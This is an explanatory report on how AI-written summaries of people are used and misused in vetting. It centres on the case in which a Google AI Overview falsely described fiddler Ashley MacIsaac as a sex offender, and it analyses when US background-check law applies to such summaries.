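# Vetting people with AI summaries: accuracy, human review and legal duties

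## What an AI summary of a person is, and who acts on it

An AI summary of a person is a text, label or score that an artificial intelligence system produces about a named individual, either from sources such as web pages and records or from its training. Concert bookers, landlords, employers and journalists use these summaries to make decisions about people they do not know. Many countries have rules for an older way of vetting strangers, the background check run on court, police or credit records. An AI summary takes a few seconds and often costs nothing, and the person it describes may never hear of it. It can also be badly wrong, as it was for a Canadian musician in December 2025.

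### The MacIsaac case

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, has won three Junos, Canada's main music awards, and has been well known in the country since the 1990s. He was due to headline a concert on 19 December 2025 at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, but the community's leadership withdrew. Townsend, in *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him as a sex offender*, relays MacIsaac's recollection of the chief's message: "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions." MacIsaac had no criminal convictions. His only real encounter with the criminal law ended in 2001 with an absolute discharge for possessing marijuana, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssaac says AI content may have defamed him*.

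The convictions came from Google's AI Overview, the AI-written text that often appears above the ordinary search results. The fullest account of its wording is in MacIsaac's later statement of claim, quoted in National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). Members of the community had seen overviews falsely suggesting that a court had sentenced him for "sexual assault and internet luring" and placed him on a sex offender registry for 20 years. After they complained, the concert was cancelled. CKOM, a radio station's news site, cites the same claim but also lists assault causing bodily harm. In interviews in December, MacIsaac had given a slightly different list, which included assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor. He may have misremembered, or different searches may have produced different text.

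MacIsaac said he later learned that the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada. Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, places that man in Newfoundland. Some reports give the two men the same name, but the more careful ones say they share only a surname, a difference that greatly affects how easily someone could have noticed the mix-up. Google did not identify the cause in its public statement. Its spokesperson said the company uses cases where its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context" to improve them. Still, when the National Post searched for the Newfoundland man's offences in May 2026, the search returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician.

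The First Nation apologised in public. In a statement that Godin reproduces, it wrote that its decisions rested on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search" and called the affair a case of mistaken identity. MacIsaac accepted the apology but did not want to reschedule at once, because he doubted that the correct information could spread within a week. The council could not undo all of the harm. MacIsaac told the Canadian Press news agency that he feared for his safety when he walked on stage for another performance a few days after learning of the overview. He also speculated that the same misinformation might have led to the cancellation of a concert in Mexico earlier that year.

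In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million, alleging that the company itself had published the overview and had designed the feature defectively. In an early brief, *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the Canadian Press reported him as saying that Google had apologised, but his statement of claim denies that it ever did. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that a notice filed on 29 July 2026 ended the suit without giving a reason, before anything in the claim had been tested. The case is therefore good evidence of how a false summary spreads, but it doesn't show what Canadian law requires of Google.

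### Who could have caught the error

This check involved the same four parties as almost any other of its kind: the source of the facts, the provider whose AI system writes the summary, the subject whom the summary is about, and the gatekeeper who controls access to what the subject wants.

The sources here were the publishers of the articles about the Newfoundland man, and nobody has reported that they got anything wrong. A court reporter can print a full name, age and home town so that readers can tell the offender from a namesake, but cannot foresee that a search system will put the article alongside a fiddler's biography.

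Google, the provider, was in a far better position because its system had both the articles and the musician's biography, which presumably disagreed on first name, place of residence and occupation. The company could also have shown no overview. It is not hard for software to recognise a statement that a named living person has committed a sex crime, and a plain list of links would have served the searcher well enough. In many other checks, a screening vendor, a company that sells reports, scores or summaries about people to gatekeepers, takes the provider's place or stands between the provider and the gatekeeper. The vendor can make the same comparison, often with better material, such as a date of birth from an application form.

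The chief and council decided whether the concert went ahead. They could have opened the articles and checked the first name, or searched for news reports of the fiddler's own trial, since a musician with three decades of press coverage is unlikely to go to prison for such offences without it being reported. They could also have asked him, and it is not certain that they did. According to the Canadian Press, the First Nation "confronted him with the summary" and then cancelled, but the chief's message, as MacIsaac remembers it, suggests the decision had already been made. The council's mistake was to treat a paragraph from a search page as proof of a criminal record. Putting the concert on hold would have been a defensible precaution, because the accusations involved children, the council's own members were complaining and the date was close.

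MacIsaac could have searched for his own name now and then, but a clean result would have proved little. According to Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled After Google AI Overview Wrongly*, Google writes each overview afresh, and nobody can predict how someone else will phrase a search about them. The subject of a summary can help most by denying a false statement and producing documents, but only if someone mentions the statement to them first.

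### How a system finds pages and writes about a person

A search overview is produced in two stages, retrieval and composition. Most systems that answer from the web work this way, though providers differ in the details.

In retrieval, the system often turns the user's words into several related queries, then searches an index, which is a stored catalogue of web pages. It ranks the pages by how well their wording and meaning fit the query, along with other signals such as the site's standing, and passes extracts from the top-ranked pages to a language model. A language model is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In composition, the model uses the query and the extracts to write an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it.

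Neither stage has to establish anyone's identity. A retrieval system treats a name mostly as a string of letters, so "MacIsaac" matches pages about many people in Atlantic Canada. The model then tends to write one coherent account of the person in the query, and it can present facts about two people as facts about one, an error known as a mistaken merge.

An ordinary page of search results gives the reader some protection against this. Each result has its own headline, site and few lines of original text, so a booker looking for the fiddler would probably have seen a crime story about a man with a different first name and moved on. An overview removes these visible boundaries between sources. Clifton van der Linden, who has researched AI misinformation at McMaster University, told the Globe and Mail, as quoted by Gizmodo, that search engines are changing "from information navigators to narrators".

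Links beside the text restore only part of what is lost. They show which pages the system associated with a passage, but a reader still has to open a page to check whether it supports the sentence and is about the right person, since even an accurate article may be about someone else.

A conventional background check starts by identifying the applicant, who supplies a full name and a date of birth, and sometimes an address or fingerprints. A clerk or a program then searches a defined set of files held by a court, a police force or a credit bureau. The result is a list of entries, or a statement that there are none. Each entry has a date and comes from an office that a person can write to, which makes it possible to request changes. For example, the Ottawa Police Service's *Request for Reconsideration* page explains that someone who has obtained a Vulnerable Sector Check, which people need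 for work with children or other vulnerable groups, can ask a panel to exclude information about incidents that did not lead to a conviction. The panel considers the date of the incident, among other things. Convictions are handled separately, through a record suspension from the Parole Board of Canada. A person who wants to dispute an AI overview has no file to cite, only a paragraph that the system wrote for one search and may never write again.

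Conventional checks can also cause harm. In a letter to police chiefs, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects that some forces release non-conviction records, and that people who had contact with the police during a mental health crisis lose jobs and volunteer placements as a result. Those records may be accurate and belong to the right person, but the association argues that employers should never have received them. That is a different fault from the one in MacIsaac's case and needs a different remedy.

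### Five kinds of output

"Looking someone up with AI" can mean using any of at least five different products, which differ in where their facts come from and how much of the underlying material the reader can see.

| Output | Where the facts come from | What the reader sees of the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Search overview | Web pages retrieved for that query | Usually links beside the text |
| Chatbot's answer | The model's training, web pages if the chatbot searches, or a mixture | Usually links if it searched; none for what comes from training |
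| Research agent's dossier | Many pages, found over a series of searches | Usually references, often more than anyone will open |
| Vendor's report or score | Public records, purchased data, online posts, the customer's own files | Varies by product; a bare score reveals nothing |
| Summary of supplied documents | A CV, references, payslips or other papers from the subject | The gatekeeper has the originals |

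The most obvious problem arises when a chatbot answers from its training. The model does not keep a library of the articles it learned from, so there may be no source for a reader to check. *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces part of a complaint against Google. In the complaint, Starbuck alleges that for nearly two years Google's AI products gave people who asked about him a "biography" full of invented sex crimes. He had already sued Meta over its AI and settled, and the false statements in that case appear to have been largely different. A second chatbot may therefore not be a reliable check on the first, because its answer may contain new errors, and where the two agree they may have learned from the same pages.

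A research agent is an AI system that plans its own searches, opens the results, follows up what it finds and writes a long report. It can be more thorough than an overview. But if it attributes the Newfoundland man's conviction to the fiddler at an early step, it may then search for the trial, find genuine coverage of it and cite that. The report then has several good references for a false statement, and a reader who counts the references instead of opening them will trust it more than a paragraph without any.

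A vendor's score, such as "high risk" or "41 out of 100", leaves out the details that a reader could check. The false paragraph about MacIsaac at least contained some, such as his supposed criminal sentence. If a score is based on different people's records merged by mistake, the reader can't see the error unless the vendor hands over the underlying records.

A summary of documents that the subject supplied is by far the easiest to check. Identity is seldom in doubt, and the gatekeeper can settle most questions by opening the CV. The summary is more likely to omit or misread something, such as by leaving out the year that explains a gap in employment or turning a mild reservation in a reference into a warning. Some products, however, span more than one row of the table. A hiring tool that summarises an application may also search the web for the applicant's name, and a gatekeeper who believes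 that everything in the result came from the CV will not think to check whether the web pages are about the applicant or someone else.

### What a person looks at before deciding

Anyone assessing such a check also needs to establish how far a human took part. Someone may check the sources by opening the pages or records behind the summary and comparing them with what is known about the subject, or may read only the summary. In other cases nobody reads anything, as when a letting platform automatically rejects every applicant whose score falls below a cut-off.

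MacIsaac's case seems to belong in the middle. People read the overview, believed it and acted on it, and nothing in the apology that Godin reproduces suggests that they checked anything beyond the search. Several members of the community, the chief and a council were involved, but none of them provided a second opinion, because they were all relying on AI text from the same search engine. The accusation also reached the council as a complaint from the community's own members, which made it harder to dismiss than a search result alone.

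Most people probably read only the summary most of the time. According to EMARKETER's *Google faces first major publisher lawsuit over AI Overviews*, only 8% of Google users whose search triggered an AI Overview clicked through to a search result. That figure covers searches of every kind, and someone deciding whether to hire a stranger may well take more care than someone looking up a recipe. But overviews are meant to save people the click, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, also makes people less likely to look further.

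The boundaries are less firm than the three descriptions suggest. A manager who approves forty rejections from a column of scores has formally made forty decisions. If that manager had neither the time nor the evidence to change any of them, the review was nominal, and the applicants were hardly better off than if a program had sent the letters. Likewise, a booker who clicks on a link and sees the word "convicted" beside the right surname has opened a source without checking it. It would have helped MacIsaac if somebody had asked whether the article was about him.

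When no person reads the summary, that question comes up only if the provider or the vendor has built it into the software. The subject is also less likely to find out, because a filter can drop a name from a list of candidates without sending any message. MacIsaac learned of the overview only because a chief wrote to him and gave a reason, and he still wonders how many other promoters looked him up and never called.

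## How bookers, landlords, employers and journalists use AI summaries

Most figures on how common AI checks are come from hiring, because researchers seem to question employers more often than the other groups. Nobody counts the promoters who look up a performer, read something alarming and book someone else. The evidence on bookers, landlords and journalists is mainly product descriptions and a few cases that became public.

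### Employers

Employers usually use AI summaries to decide whom to interview. An employer may have hundreds of applications for one post and a few days to get through them, so many use hiring software that extracts job titles, dates and skills from each CV and compares them with the job description. The recruiter then sees a short profile, a match score or a ranked list. Recruiters type in very little because the material comes from the applicants. Some also use AI to condense applicants' long written answers, according to a 2026 study by the vendor Willo, reported in People Matters' *52% of recruiters use AI tools*.

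The main attraction is speed. *Reading Between the Lines* (Cohen, Shani and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which an AI system screened CVs 11 times faster than people did, but the paper's own experiment shows that recruiters may lose accuracy. Several models labelled CVs as junior, mid-level or senior. The collection included invented CVs that overstated or understated the same career. GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, labelled 78.6% of the CVs correctly, compared with 81.2% for a simple statistical method based on word frequencies and 90.6% for the best specially trained model. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, but a recruiter who filters for "senior" would still miss any senior candidates whom the software labelled as junior or mid-level.

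The most useful recent US survey is *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, the professional association for human resources (HR) staff. In December 2025, 39% of the HR professionals surveyed said their organisation had adopted AI in HR, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Adoption in HR was higher in large organisations, at 60% of those with at least 5,000 employees against 33% of those with fewer than 100. The exact sample size is uncertain, since SHRM gives it as 1,908 people in the main text and 1,722 in the methodology. The 27% also includes employers that never use AI on an applicant's file, because SHRM counts writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses, along with screening and matching CVs.

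Companies that serve job seekers report much higher numbers. Bramwell, in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, describes a 2026 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers for Resume Genius, in which 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring and 35% said it used AI to screen or rank applications. Surveys like this bring their sponsors publicity and are best treated as leads. In Britain, Onrec's *Rise of AI in recruitment creating trust gap between employers and jobseekers* reports that the professional body CIPD found 31% of organisations using AI or machine learning in hiring in 2024, up from 16% in 2022. Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, a peer-reviewed study of New Jersey employers, conclude that use "remains modest". They also found that these employers consistently use AI more for non-managerial jobs than for managerial ones.

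It is much less clear how often software rejects people before anyone reads their applications. In the survey that Bramwell describes, 6% of hiring managers said AI could reject or advance candidates with limited human review. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, also from 2026, 65% said AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. O'Bannon's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports that this second survey sampled 1,000 US hiring managers, 27% of whom did not use AI in hiring decisions. If the 65% is a share of the same 1,000 people, then about nine in ten employers that use AI let it reject applicants unseen, which is hard to believe.

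Wording probably accounts for part of the gap. A rule that turns away everyone without a driving licence rejects people before human review, and some respondents may even count software that only sends the rejection letters. For *Shaping the Future of Recruitment*, Liu, Eaton and colleagues surveyed 233 organisations between March and June 2023 and asked about separate steps in hiring. Among those with at least one AI hiring tool, 38% used AI at least sometimes to score or rank applicants, and 57% used it at least sometimes for "enacting decisions", a category that included telling applicants the result.

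Employers can also be wrong about how much of their hiring is automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most of them regarded their tools as decision support, but the ICO concluded that in practice they were making solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with serious effects in which no person takes a meaningful part. The ICO's own wording is slightly more cautious. It says many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean*. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that only a little over 30 employers took part and that they volunteered. As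 volunteers, they were probably not the most careless employers. HR managers who answer surveys may make the same mistake, in which case more rejections go unreviewed than they report.

Rejected applicants typically get a standard message or no reply. The ICO expects employers to tell candidates when they use automation and to give them a simple way to challenge the result and ask for human review, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. In the US, 57% of the HR professionals in SHRM's survey who worked in states with rules on AI in employment did not know about those rules.

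Social-media screening uses information from outside the application. Typically the employer sends a vendor the candidate's name and some identifying details, and the vendor returns a report flagging posts it considers worrying. Fisher Phillips' *Employers turn to AI to screen candidates’ social media* suggests that someone outside the hiring decision read the results and pass on only what is relevant to the job, so that the hiring manager does not learn of a candidate's pregnancy or religion.

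The usual figure, that 70% of employers check candidates' social media, is out of date. Security Magazine's *70 Percent Of Employers Check Candidates’ Social Media Profiles* (2018) traces it to a Harris Poll of just over 1,000 hiring managers in April 2018, in which 57% of those who checked had found something that made them turn a candidate down. A 2025 press release from the American Staffing Association, *44% of Working Americans See Active Personal Social Media Presence*, repeated both numbers as if they were current. SHRM found a much lower share in 2015, when 43% of HR professionals said they screened candidates through social media or online searches. According to Ferretly's *The most quoted statistic about online conduct and hiring*, there has been no major employer study of social-media checks since 2020. Ferretly sells such checks, so it has little reason to question a figure that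 makes them look normal.

Some hiring managers simply type a name into a search engine or chatbot, which usually leaves no trace in the employer's files. In an August 2025 survey of 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices, 57% said the company used AI in hiring, and 63% of those said it used AI for "researching applicants". That is roughly 36% of all the companies, as HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* presents the results, though "researching applicants" could mean anything from a LinkedIn search to a full dossier. Such surveys may also undercount this use, because a manager who reads the overview at the top of an ordinary web search may not think of that as using AI.

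Job applicants can't always tell whether a company is looking beyond their application. In a US lawsuit, applicants allege that the hiring-software company Eightfold gathered information about them that they had never put in their applications, the National Law Review reports.

### Landlords

A landlord decides whether to let a home to an applicant and on what terms, such as a larger deposit or a guarantor. In the United States, the applicant commonly fills in a form, pays a fee and agrees to a check, and the landlord or letting agent orders a report from a screening vendor. The report typically covers credit history, eviction cases and criminal records, often with a score or a recommendation to accept, refuse or ask for more security. An online report can arrive within minutes. A large letting company may apply a cut-off score to every applicant, while the owner of two flats is more likely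 to read the report.

A landlord who opens the report may not read all of it. If the first page has a score and the landlord has three similar applicants, there is little incentive to look up an eviction case on page six, even though the court may have dismissed it or the tenant may have been somebody else. Checking also takes time, during which an empty flat earns nothing and the other applicants may go elsewhere.

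Vendors can calculate such a score with older statistical methods and don't need a language model. Language models are more useful for the paperwork around the score. They can read payslips and bank statements, condense references, or shorten a long report to a paragraph. Each of these tasks produces an AI summary, which the landlord may treat as part of the vendor's report even when a separate program wrote it. The landlord could then mistake an error in reading a payslip for a failed background check.

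A small landlord who asks a chatbot about an applicant instead of using a screening vendor loses the safeguards of a conventional check, and no company has agreed to investigate disputes. The landlord may type only a name and a town, perhaps with the application form pasted in. No one knows how many landlords do this. An applicant who loses a flat this way will probably hear that it went to someone else, which is also what most rejected applicants hear when nobody suspected them of anything.

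### Bookers and event organisers

Promoters, conference organisers and sponsors decide whom to put in front of an audience. Few small organisers have an HR department, and almost all the evidence on how they vet people comes from single cases. Apart from MacIsaac's, the best-documented case is Seattle Worldcon 2025, that year's volunteer-run World Science Fiction Convention.

More than 1,300 people applied to speak on panels at Seattle Worldcon 2025. The convention's chair wrote in *Statement From Worldcon Chair* (2025) that vetting one person by hand could take 10 to 30 minutes and that a script using ChatGPT had saved "literally hundreds of hours". A week later, the convention's *May 6th Statement From Chair and Program Division Head* described the full procedure. Thirty volunteers, each in charge of a subject area, first chose the people they wanted to invite. A vetting team then gave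 ChatGPT their names and asked it to "evaluate each person for scandals", including homophobia, harassment and fraud, and to provide sources. Team members opened the links, and the head of programming made the final decision. Fewer than five people were to lose their invitations as a result, and none had yet received a refusal.

This was a far better check than the one that led to MacIsaac losing his concert, because somebody asked for sources and somebody read them. It was weakest when ChatGPT found nothing. The chair's first statement refers to checking "any purported negative results", with further searches where necessary, so a speaker could have passed without a second look if ChatGPT had missed their record or confused it with a blameless namesake's. The prompt's only guidance on identity was that the people were typically authors, artists or similar in science fiction and fantasy.

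Once the organisers had published the prompt, people could try it on themselves. One commenter under the May statement wrote that ChatGPT had credited them with two awards they never won and omitted the ones they had won. They also said it had confused a finalist for that year's Hugo Awards with a sexual abuser from Romania. Nobody has verified either claim, but searching by name alone can easily produce both kinds of error.

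The time saved may also have been less than the chair suggested. At 10 to 30 minutes each, 1,300 searches would take about 220 to 650 hours, but the team vetted only the people the subject leads had already chosen, and the organisers did not say how many there were.

The applicants learned that ChatGPT had been used from the chair's statement, months after the vetting had begun. One of them asked to see and dispute what it had written about them. The organisers released the prompt and promised an outside audit, refunds and fresh vetting by new volunteers without generative AI, but the May statement did not offer anyone their own results. Gizmodo (2025) reported that three people involved in the convention resigned, including two Hugo Awards administrators. Much of the anger and the apology concerned the use of authors' books to train ChatGPT. That is a serious grievance, but it meant that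 rather little was said about whether the results were about the right people.

Commercial bookers can buy a similar check. Justify's *Creator risk reports* offers brands a screening of up to seven years of an online creator's posts on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and X. It is unclear how much of the screening AI does. A creator who loses a sponsorship over an old post may be able to guess why, but a musician whom a promoter drops after reading an AI overview has no such clue. The promoter may also have no record of the decision except an unsent email.

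### Journalists

Reporters research people to decide whether to trust a source, what to ask and what to print. They may use a search overview, a chatbot or a research agent, and may have minutes for a breaking story or months for an investigation. The person they are researching may learn of an allegation when the reporter asks for comment, or only when the article is published. A newsroom's mistake can also spread further than a letting office's, because search systems can retrieve a false statement once a news site has published it. The next person to vet the subject then finds what looks like independent confirmation.

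The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material. Under that rule, an AI summary of a person is roughly like an anonymous tip. If it mentions a conviction, the reporter has to find that conviction in the court register, under the right name and date of birth, before writing about it.

The rule is sound, but it works only if somebody applies it. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times ran a syndicated summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI. Most of the books did not exist, though the list attributed them to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A search of any bookseller's website would have exposed the error. An invented criminal conviction would do more harm to the person named and be much harder to disprove.

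AI research can also mislead a reporter by leaving things out. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) had eight language models write background checks on 200 news outlets, covering matters such as ownership, political leaning and failed fact checks. They compared the results with profiles by volunteers at the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Every model missed most of the material. The AI texts matched 24% to 30% of the facts in the reference profiles and contradicted 5% to 11%. Giving the models relevant web pages helped most of them, but only by a few percentage points at best. The models were older or smaller than today's best, and many of their texts were short, which limited how many facts they could contain. The study also covered news outlets, not people. Even so, a reporter should hesitate to conclude from a clean AI profile of a source that there was nothing to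 find.

### Reputation reports on anyone

Bookers, landlords, employers and journalists can buy a finished report instead of writing their own prompts. Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company, sells what it calls reputation reports on people with an online presence. *WhiteBridge.ai Background Check Review 2025* (2025), published on a site that earns commission from the companies it lists, gives a starting price of $9 per report when bought in a bundle.

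According to *Whitebridge.ai* (2025), by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, the reports Whitebridge sells combine photos, social-media data and press mentions with a list of personality traits, dos and don'ts for talking to the person, and a check for adult, criminal, "toxic", political or religious content. The company also offers to monitor someone's online presence. It promotes the service for hiring decisions, according to noyb's complaint to the Lithuanian data protection authority (2025).

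The complaint also quotes the company's own figures from August 2025: about 2.6 million people searched for, 560,000 reports generated and almost 80,000 registered users. noyb believes the business depends largely on frightening people into buying reports on themselves, and the advertising it cites, with slogans such as "this is kinda scary", supports that. But the figures average about seven reports per registered user. Unless users repeatedly ordered the same report, or many reports went to people who never registered, most reports were about somebody else.

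The two people whom noyb represents learned of the reports by searching for their own names on Whitebridge's site. They asked the company for their data and received none, so noyb bought the reports, which contained false warnings of "sexual nudity" and "dangerous political content". When they asked for corrections, Whitebridge demanded a qualified electronic signature, a form of digital identification that most people in the EU do not have, according to the complaint. One of them had already sent a copy of her identity card. The company replied that AI now makes it easy to forge documents, which is true, but the company itself sells reports on strangers to anyone who pays.

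In response to The Record's *European AI company’s ‘reputation reports’ are inaccurate and illegal, watchdog claims*, Whitebridge said it collects data only from publicly available sources and for lawful purposes, processes it only when a client asks, and deletes reports after 30 days. noyb disputes that the sources are all public, because one complainant's report named his private Instagram account as a source. The Lithuanian authority does not appear to have published a ruling on the complaint of 29 September 2025. Deleting reports after 30 days limits how long false data stays on the company's servers, but it can also remove evidence. If an employer takes six weeks to turn someone down, the only remaining copy of the report behind the refusal may be in the employer's inbox.

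### How the four trades compare

Gatekeepers and vendors have the most legal duties when a specialist company supplies the report. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs reports about people for purposes such as jobs and housing. The FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* explains that a company that provides information about people to employers for hiring may be a consumer reporting agency under the Act, even if it does not see itself as one. Such an agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". A manager, landlord or promoter who types a name into a chatbot usually hasn't hired such a company.

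| Trade | Stakes for the subject | Speed of the decision | Records usually kept | Main existing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | A job and its income | Seconds for an automatic filter, otherwise days or weeks | Applications and scores in the hiring software; often nothing for an informal search | Discrimination law; FCRA duties for consumer reports in the US; data protection law in the UK and EU |
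| Landlords | A home, or the terms of a lease | Minutes to days | The vendor's report; often nothing for a chatbot query | Housing discrimination law; FCRA duties for consumer reports in the US; data protection law in the UK and EU |
| Bookers | A fee, an audience, a reputation | Minutes to weeks | Emails, if anything | Contract and defamation law; data protection law in the UK and EU |
| Journalists | A reputation, sometimes permanently | Minutes to months | Notes and the published article | Defamation law and newsroom codes |

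## Deciding whether US background-check law applies

Anyone running a check on a person in the United States should first find out whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers it. If it does, the company that produces the report must meet a high standard of care, the subject can see and dispute the report, and an employer needs the subject's permission before getting it. The Act makes no exception for AI. Whether it applies depends on what kind of business supplies the information and what kind of decision the information is for, so the same false paragraph can violate the Act in one case and fall outside it in another.

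### The definitions

Section 1681a of title 15 of the U.S. Code defines a consumer reporting agency by its activity. A person or company is one if it:

- acts "for monetary fees, dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis";
- regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, meaning individuals, as all or part of what it does;
- does this for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties; and
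- uses some means of interstate commerce, as practically every internet service does.

A company that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to third parties can be a consumer reporting agency, even if it only scores material from files kept by others. A letting company that researches applicants for its own flats is not one, because it doesn't supply reports to a third party.

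A consumer report is information that a consumer reporting agency communicates in writing, by word of mouth or in any other form. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal traits or way of life. Almost any AI summary of a person would meet that condition, whether it mentions a conviction or calls someone a team player. The information must also be used, collected or expected to be used, at least in part, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that the Act authorises.

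Under the Act, employment covers hiring, promotion, reassignment and keeping one's job. The Act does not name housing, but it covers reports on tenants under a general category for a "legitimate business need" in a transaction that the consumer started. Bookings are harder to classify because most performers are independent contractors. In a 2011 report, FTC staff read "employment purposes" broadly enough to include owner-drivers and volunteers. Some federal trial courts have since held that independent contractors are not covered.

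The Act's two main definitions are circular: an agency is a business that furnishes consumer reports, and a consumer report is one that comes from an agency. *What Is a Consumer Reporting Agency?*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Consumer Attorneys, treats this as a strength because courts must judge a company by what it does with information, whatever it calls itself. But companies can also benefit from the circularity, because if a supplier is not an agency, its summary is not a consumer report, even when an employer rejects someone solely because of it. Bussing overlooks this limit in *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't*, writing that the Act applies to "pretty much all kinds of data collection about a person for employment decisions".

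The law also excludes a report "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the subject and whoever makes the report, such as a former landlord's account of unpaid rent. Another exclusion lets recruiters pass on what they learn from interviewing a candidate's referees and acquaintances, but only if the candidate agrees before the recruiter collects anything. A service that builds candidate profiles without telling anyone could not use this exclusion.

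### What the agency and the user must do

An agency may provide a consumer report only for the purposes listed in section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*. The list includes credit, insurance, employment, a legitimate business need and the subject's own written instructions. For an employment report, the employer must also certify to the agency that it has informed the applicant and obtained consent, will follow the required steps before rejecting an applicant, and will not use the information to discriminate illegally.

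Section 1681e(b) contains the duty that matters most for AI summaries, which is to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The duty concerns an agency's methods, so one false report does not automatically breach it, and a low overall error rate does not excuse an agency that skipped an easy check, such as comparing dates of birth. Courts weigh the harm an error could do against the burden of preventing it. They also commonly treat a report as inaccurate if it is literally true but seriously misleading, such as a summary that mentions an eviction case but not that the court dismissed it. An agency that uses a language model to write its summaries would presumably have to show how it checks for omissions as well as fabrications.

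Whether this duty covers a score on its own is less settled. In a class action against Equifax, a large US credit bureau, the company argued that it could reasonably read section 1681e(b) as not applying to credit scores. The law firm Duane Morris reports that Judge May let the claim survive a motion to dismiss, noting that the cases Equifax cited involved scores it had reported correctly. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, but a vendor that sells match scores for applicants could face the same question.

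A company that buys its data can still be an agency. The Act defines a reseller as an agency that merges information from other agencies' databases for its customers and keeps no database of its own. A start-up that orders a criminal-record report, has a language model condense it and sells the result to landlords would fit that description quite well. It would have to tell the original agency who the end user is and what the report is for, under section 1681e of the U.S. Code.

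Gatekeepers, like anyone else who obtains or uses a consumer report, must have a permissible purpose and certify it. An employer must also tell the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, "in a document that consists solely of the disclosure", and get written authorisation before ordering one, so a sentence in the general terms of a careers website is not enough. The rules are looser for some transport jobs for which people apply remotely. Landlords don't need a separate consent form. Employers and landlords must both give certain notices to anyone they turn down because of a report, and an employer must send the person a copy of the report before rejecting them.

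### Five common checks

An employer who asks a general chatbot about an applicant is probably outside the Act. The employer is not an agency, because it is evaluating the applicant for itself. The chatbot company is closer to being one, because it sells subscriptions and arguably assembles and evaluates information when its system searches the web for a named person and composes an answer. But the company offers the product for questions of every kind and does not ask why users want the information, so it may lack the purpose the Act requires. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the matter. The answer could well change if the company advertised its chatbot for screening applicants or sold HR departments a version for that use. For now, an employer can probably act on a chatbot's answer without the consent form that a conventional background report requires, even though the chatbot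 is less reliable.

A vendor that sells AI-written dossiers to employers for hiring is an agency because it charges money, gathers and evaluates information about individuals as its business, and supplies the result to others for employment purposes. The Act covers "any information", so this holds even if a model wrote the text and every source was public. A vendor's status is less certain when it sells profiles to the general public and some buyers happen to be employers. The company's marketing, its terms and what it does to enforce them then matter. Whitebridge, which according to noyb promotes its reports for hiring decisions, would have trouble denying that purpose if it sold them to American employers.

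The law applies most clearly to a tenant-screening company that uses a language model to summarise court records. The company was an agency when clerks wrote the summaries, and using a model does not change its duties. If the model turns a dismissed case into a judgment against the tenant, the screening company is accountable for its procedures. The model's supplier is probably not an agency, because it provides a tool and has no part in selling the reports. If the landlord pastes the same court records into a chatbot instead of using a screening company, it is uncertain whether the law applies, as in the first example.

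The Act almost certainly does not cover a booker who reads a search overview. The search company does not charge for the overview, and it writes overviews on all kinds of subjects, not only people. A court would therefore be unlikely to find that the company assembles the information in order to furnish consumer reports, and would then not need to decide whether a concert booking counts as employment. If the MacIsaac affair had happened in the United States, the FCRA would probably have given him no claim against Google or the people who cancelled his concert.

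Journalists are also outside the Act when they vet a source, since they are not deciding whether the source is eligible for anything on the list. The Act mainly affects them by restricting which reports they can obtain. A reporter has no permissible purpose for ordering a tenant-screening or employment report on a politician, so obtaining one would be unlawful unless the politician had agreed in writing. A newsroom that checks someone it wants to hire has the same duties under the Act as any other employer.

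### When a company forbids the use

Many suppliers forbid customers to use their information for hiring or housing. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use barred users from relying on output about a person for anything that could have a "legal or material impact on that person", such as employment or housing decisions. Whether such a clause keeps a company outside the FCRA depends largely on whether it matches how the company does business.

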